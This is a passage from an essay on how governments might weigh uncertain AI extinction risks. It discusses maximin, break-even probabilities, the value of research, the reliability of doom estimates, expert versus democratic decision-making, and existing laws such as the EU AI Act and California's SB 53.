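Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* calls maximin appealing under uncertainty, particularly for extremely bad outcomes. He was more critical in *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), which called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general and noted that it had never had a formal role in American policy. He still allowed four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating the worst case anyway. The other two apply when nobody can assign probabilities and when extreme disasters are unusually likely compared with moderate ones.

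AI may qualify as a case of unknown probabilities, but maximin still works badly for it. John Rawls, the philosopher who did most to make the rule respectable, thought it suited people who care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Many people care a great deal about the cures that AI might bring. Maximin may also fail to favor either halting or continuing AI development. If a halt in one country could lead a less careful country to build superintelligence, then extinction is the worst outcome of both choices, and the rule ranks them equally. Gardiner would apply maximin only to realistic threats, which keeps governments from preparing for every imaginable disaster, but deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough judgment of probability.

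Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that officials can't avoid probabilities. A pedestrian at a crossing acts as if she had judged the chance of an accident, whether she crosses or stays. Similarly, a government that rejects the $1 trillion programme acts as if the risk were below 0.1%, even if it refuses to name a figure. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't make a government's guess about extinction as good as the pedestrian's guess about traffic, which is based on thousands of earlier crossings.

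Phillips-Robins wanted to add guidance on catastrophic risks to Circular A-4, the document that tells American agencies how to analyse regulations. He preferred cost-benefit analysis to precaution, partly because it is so entrenched that trying to replace it would be hopeless. He also wanted agencies to carefully explain their reasoning in words whenever the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a disaster that kills 1 million people, a 2% chance of one that kills 10 million, and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are 40,000, 200,000 and 1 million, so most of the total comes from the largest disaster, for which the evidence is likely to be weakest.

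### Paying to find out

Officials who don't know whether the risk is above or below the break-even point can pay for research. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The average is about 0.5%, so if they must decide now, they should start the $1 trillion programme. But if the true risk is 0.01%, the programme's expected benefit is only $100 billion, which is $900 billion less than it costs. Research that revealed the true figure first would have a 50% chance of preventing that loss, so it would be worth up to $450 billion, provided the delay was not too dangerous.

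Sunstein (2006) made a related proposal in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He wrote that when regulators don't know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. For AI, a government might create the legal power to stop a dangerous training run and work out how to verify compliance, without stopping anything yet. An option is worthless if the danger arrives before anyone can use it, so people who expect superintelligence within a few years have less reason to be satisfied with one.

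To judge whether research is worthwhile, officials need to know how much of an estimate rests on evidence. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so your "belief" in a star, in his technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is 4/6. Guessing from the sides you have seen gives a probability of 1/3.

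A doom estimate can hide the same differences. According to Lohn, the 25% given by the worried group in the 2023 study could mean that the evidence is 25% for catastrophe and 75% against, with nothing left to learn. It could also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. Research would be pointless in the first case and extremely valuable in the second. Lohn therefore advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

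Those questions are sensible, but the arithmetic built on them is less reliable. Lohn combines the beliefs of two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, but 3% or 4.2%, depending on the formula, if they are evidence against catastrophe. He acknowledges that the methods can give strange and varied results, and that the answers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Announcing that extinction is "99.7% plausible", as it would be in the case with 99.6% unknown, is also dangerous because many listeners would think it was almost certain.

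### Measures that are worthwhile anyway

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers might be an example, since criminals already attack them. If a precaution brings other benefits worth B, the break-even probability becomes (C − B) / (rL). When B is at least as large as C, the precaution is worth taking whatever the doom estimate, so officials don't have to defend one.

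Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they give up on earth. Some people include everyone who might ever live in L, the loss from extinction. As L grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. In the $1 trillion example, someone who values each life at $1.25 million and expects 120 trillion future people should pay for the programme even at 1 in 15 million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any cost, so the size of the probability no longer affects the result.

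But an enormous L doesn't justify every precaution. If the precaution could also cause extinction, C / (rL) approaches zero as L grows, but q / r stays the same. The precaution is then justified only if it removes more risk of extinction than it adds. Someone who cares a great deal about future people should want very good reason to believe it does before supporting a drastic measure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning also extends beyond the wager. They note that even without counting future generations, a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic steps, possibly including a halt to AI development. They dispute the 1% estimate but do not object to multiplying it by the number of lives at stake.

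A reader asked in reply whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Suppose a set of self-financing measures would remove 2% of the risk, while a stronger programme would remove 10% at a net cost of $1 trillion. The table shows the expected gain from each, again assuming the loss is $10,000 trillion.

| Probability of extinction | Self-financing measures | Stronger programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
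| 0.01% | $20 billion | −$900 billion |
| 0.1% | $200 billion | $0 |
| 1% | $2 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 10% | $20 trillion | $99 trillion |

The stronger programme is better whenever the probability is above 0.125%, so a government that stops at the self-financing measures is still relying on a judgment about the probability. If it stops there and the risk is really 10%, it gives up $79 trillion. If it adopts the stronger programme and the risk is really 0.01%, it loses $920 billion.

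Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that restrictions would increase the risk, making r negative, or that anyone who wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. People exposed to the danger could reply that the companies should bear that burden.

### Who should do the calculation

Sunstein fears that elected politicians will turn public alarm directly into law. In his 2002 essay, he proposed giving specialists a larger role by having them review proposed legislation and by delegating more decisions to agencies partly insulated from short-term fear. He cited the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that examines the costs and benefits of regulations. It can encourage rules with large benefits as well as discourage wasteful ones, so in principle it could also correct complacency.

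American courts have sometimes forced agencies to consider probability. In a 1980 case on toxic substances at work, the Supreme Court suggested that a one-in-a-billion risk of cancer would not be serious enough to regulate but that one in a thousand might be. The workplace safety agency later treated 1.64 in 1,000 as significant and 0.6 in 100,000 as close to safe. By that standard, even the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, 0.38% or 3.8 in 1,000, is significant. But the agency has to support its figures with evidence about the chemical, and a company could easily challenge a rule based on a survey of opinions.

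Courts have also objected to how much a regulation costs per life saved. One rejected a ban on asbestos products, noting that the ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43–76 million for each life saved. The imaginary AI programme would cost $1.25 million per expected life saved if the probability is 0.1%, and about $19 billion if it is 1 in 15 million.

The democratic objection is that people may reasonably want something other than saving the most lives for the money. In 1994 Joe Biden, then a senator, questioned Stephen Breyer, a Supreme Court nominee who had written in favour of more expert control over risk regulation. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) reports that Biden said Americans knew coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors and still feared the reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

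Sunstein's best evidence for siding with the experts comes from cases where the public seems to have the facts wrong. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. Radioactive waste was among the public's top five concerns, but the experts did not rank it at all. Indoor radon was among the public's lowest concerns, but the experts ranked it high. The agency noted with concern that its spending seemed to follow the public's priorities.

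Sunstein thinks governments should neither ignore public fear nor simply obey it. Fear is itself a harm, and it causes further harm when people stop flying or opening their mail. If information fails to calm people, he thinks a government can reasonably take an inexpensive step that does. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare this to mounted police, whose horses reassure people at night even if squad cars catch more criminals. But in AI policy, a reassuring but ineffective measure could calm people who have good reason to worry.

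Insulated experts are also less helpful when they disagree. If a programme had a break-even probability of 1%, a panel resembling the tournament's experts would approve it and one resembling its superforecasters would reject it. Whoever appointed the panel would in effect make the decision, and voters might never notice. Experts could instead publish ranges for p, r and C, and leave elected politicians to decide how to value future generations and how much freedom to give up. Phillips-Robins proposed something close to this. An order would require agencies to report each year on relevant catastrophic risks, including experts' estimates of how likely and how large each risk is, and how uncertain those estimates are.

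### What governments have done

A limited search found no AI law, regulation or official assessment that uses a doom estimate to set a rule. Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned AI. He added that the Supreme Court had in some circumstances allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero.

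According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. This is consistent with a high doom estimate like Hubinger's, which concerns future systems. A government deciding whether to restrict the next generation of systems would need to know how quickly the report's conclusion might change.

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it doesn't set a probability of catastrophe at which a model becomes too dangerous. Instead, it presumes that a general-purpose model is capable enough to bring extra duties if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single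 incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't define either term as a percentage.

Lawmakers can check computing power and count deaths, so these thresholds are easier to enforce than a doom estimate. They are imperfect substitutes for probability, because a model trained with less computing power might be more dangerous than one trained with more. Howell (2024) objects in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that AI regulation relies on risk management, which can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She thinks some harm is inevitable as society learns about the technology. Accepting some harm in order to learn is reasonable when a chatbot might give bad advice, but not when the harm might be extinction.

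American environmental law provides a precedent for deciding which disasters officials must consider. Until 1986, when a project's effects were uncertain, agencies had to describe the worst case and how probable it was. The Reagan administration changed the rule so that agencies had to consider unlikely disasters only if evidence, rather than conjecture, supported them. The Supreme Court upheld the change in a case about a development that might have devastated a herd of mule deer. A similar rule for AI would require officials to decide whether doom estimates are evidence or conjecture, which is already disputed.

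An agency could avoid part of that argument by publishing a break-even probability without endorsing any doom estimate. It might report that a rule is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and list its assumptions about r, L and C. Opponents would then have to argue that the risk is lower or that an assumption is wrong.
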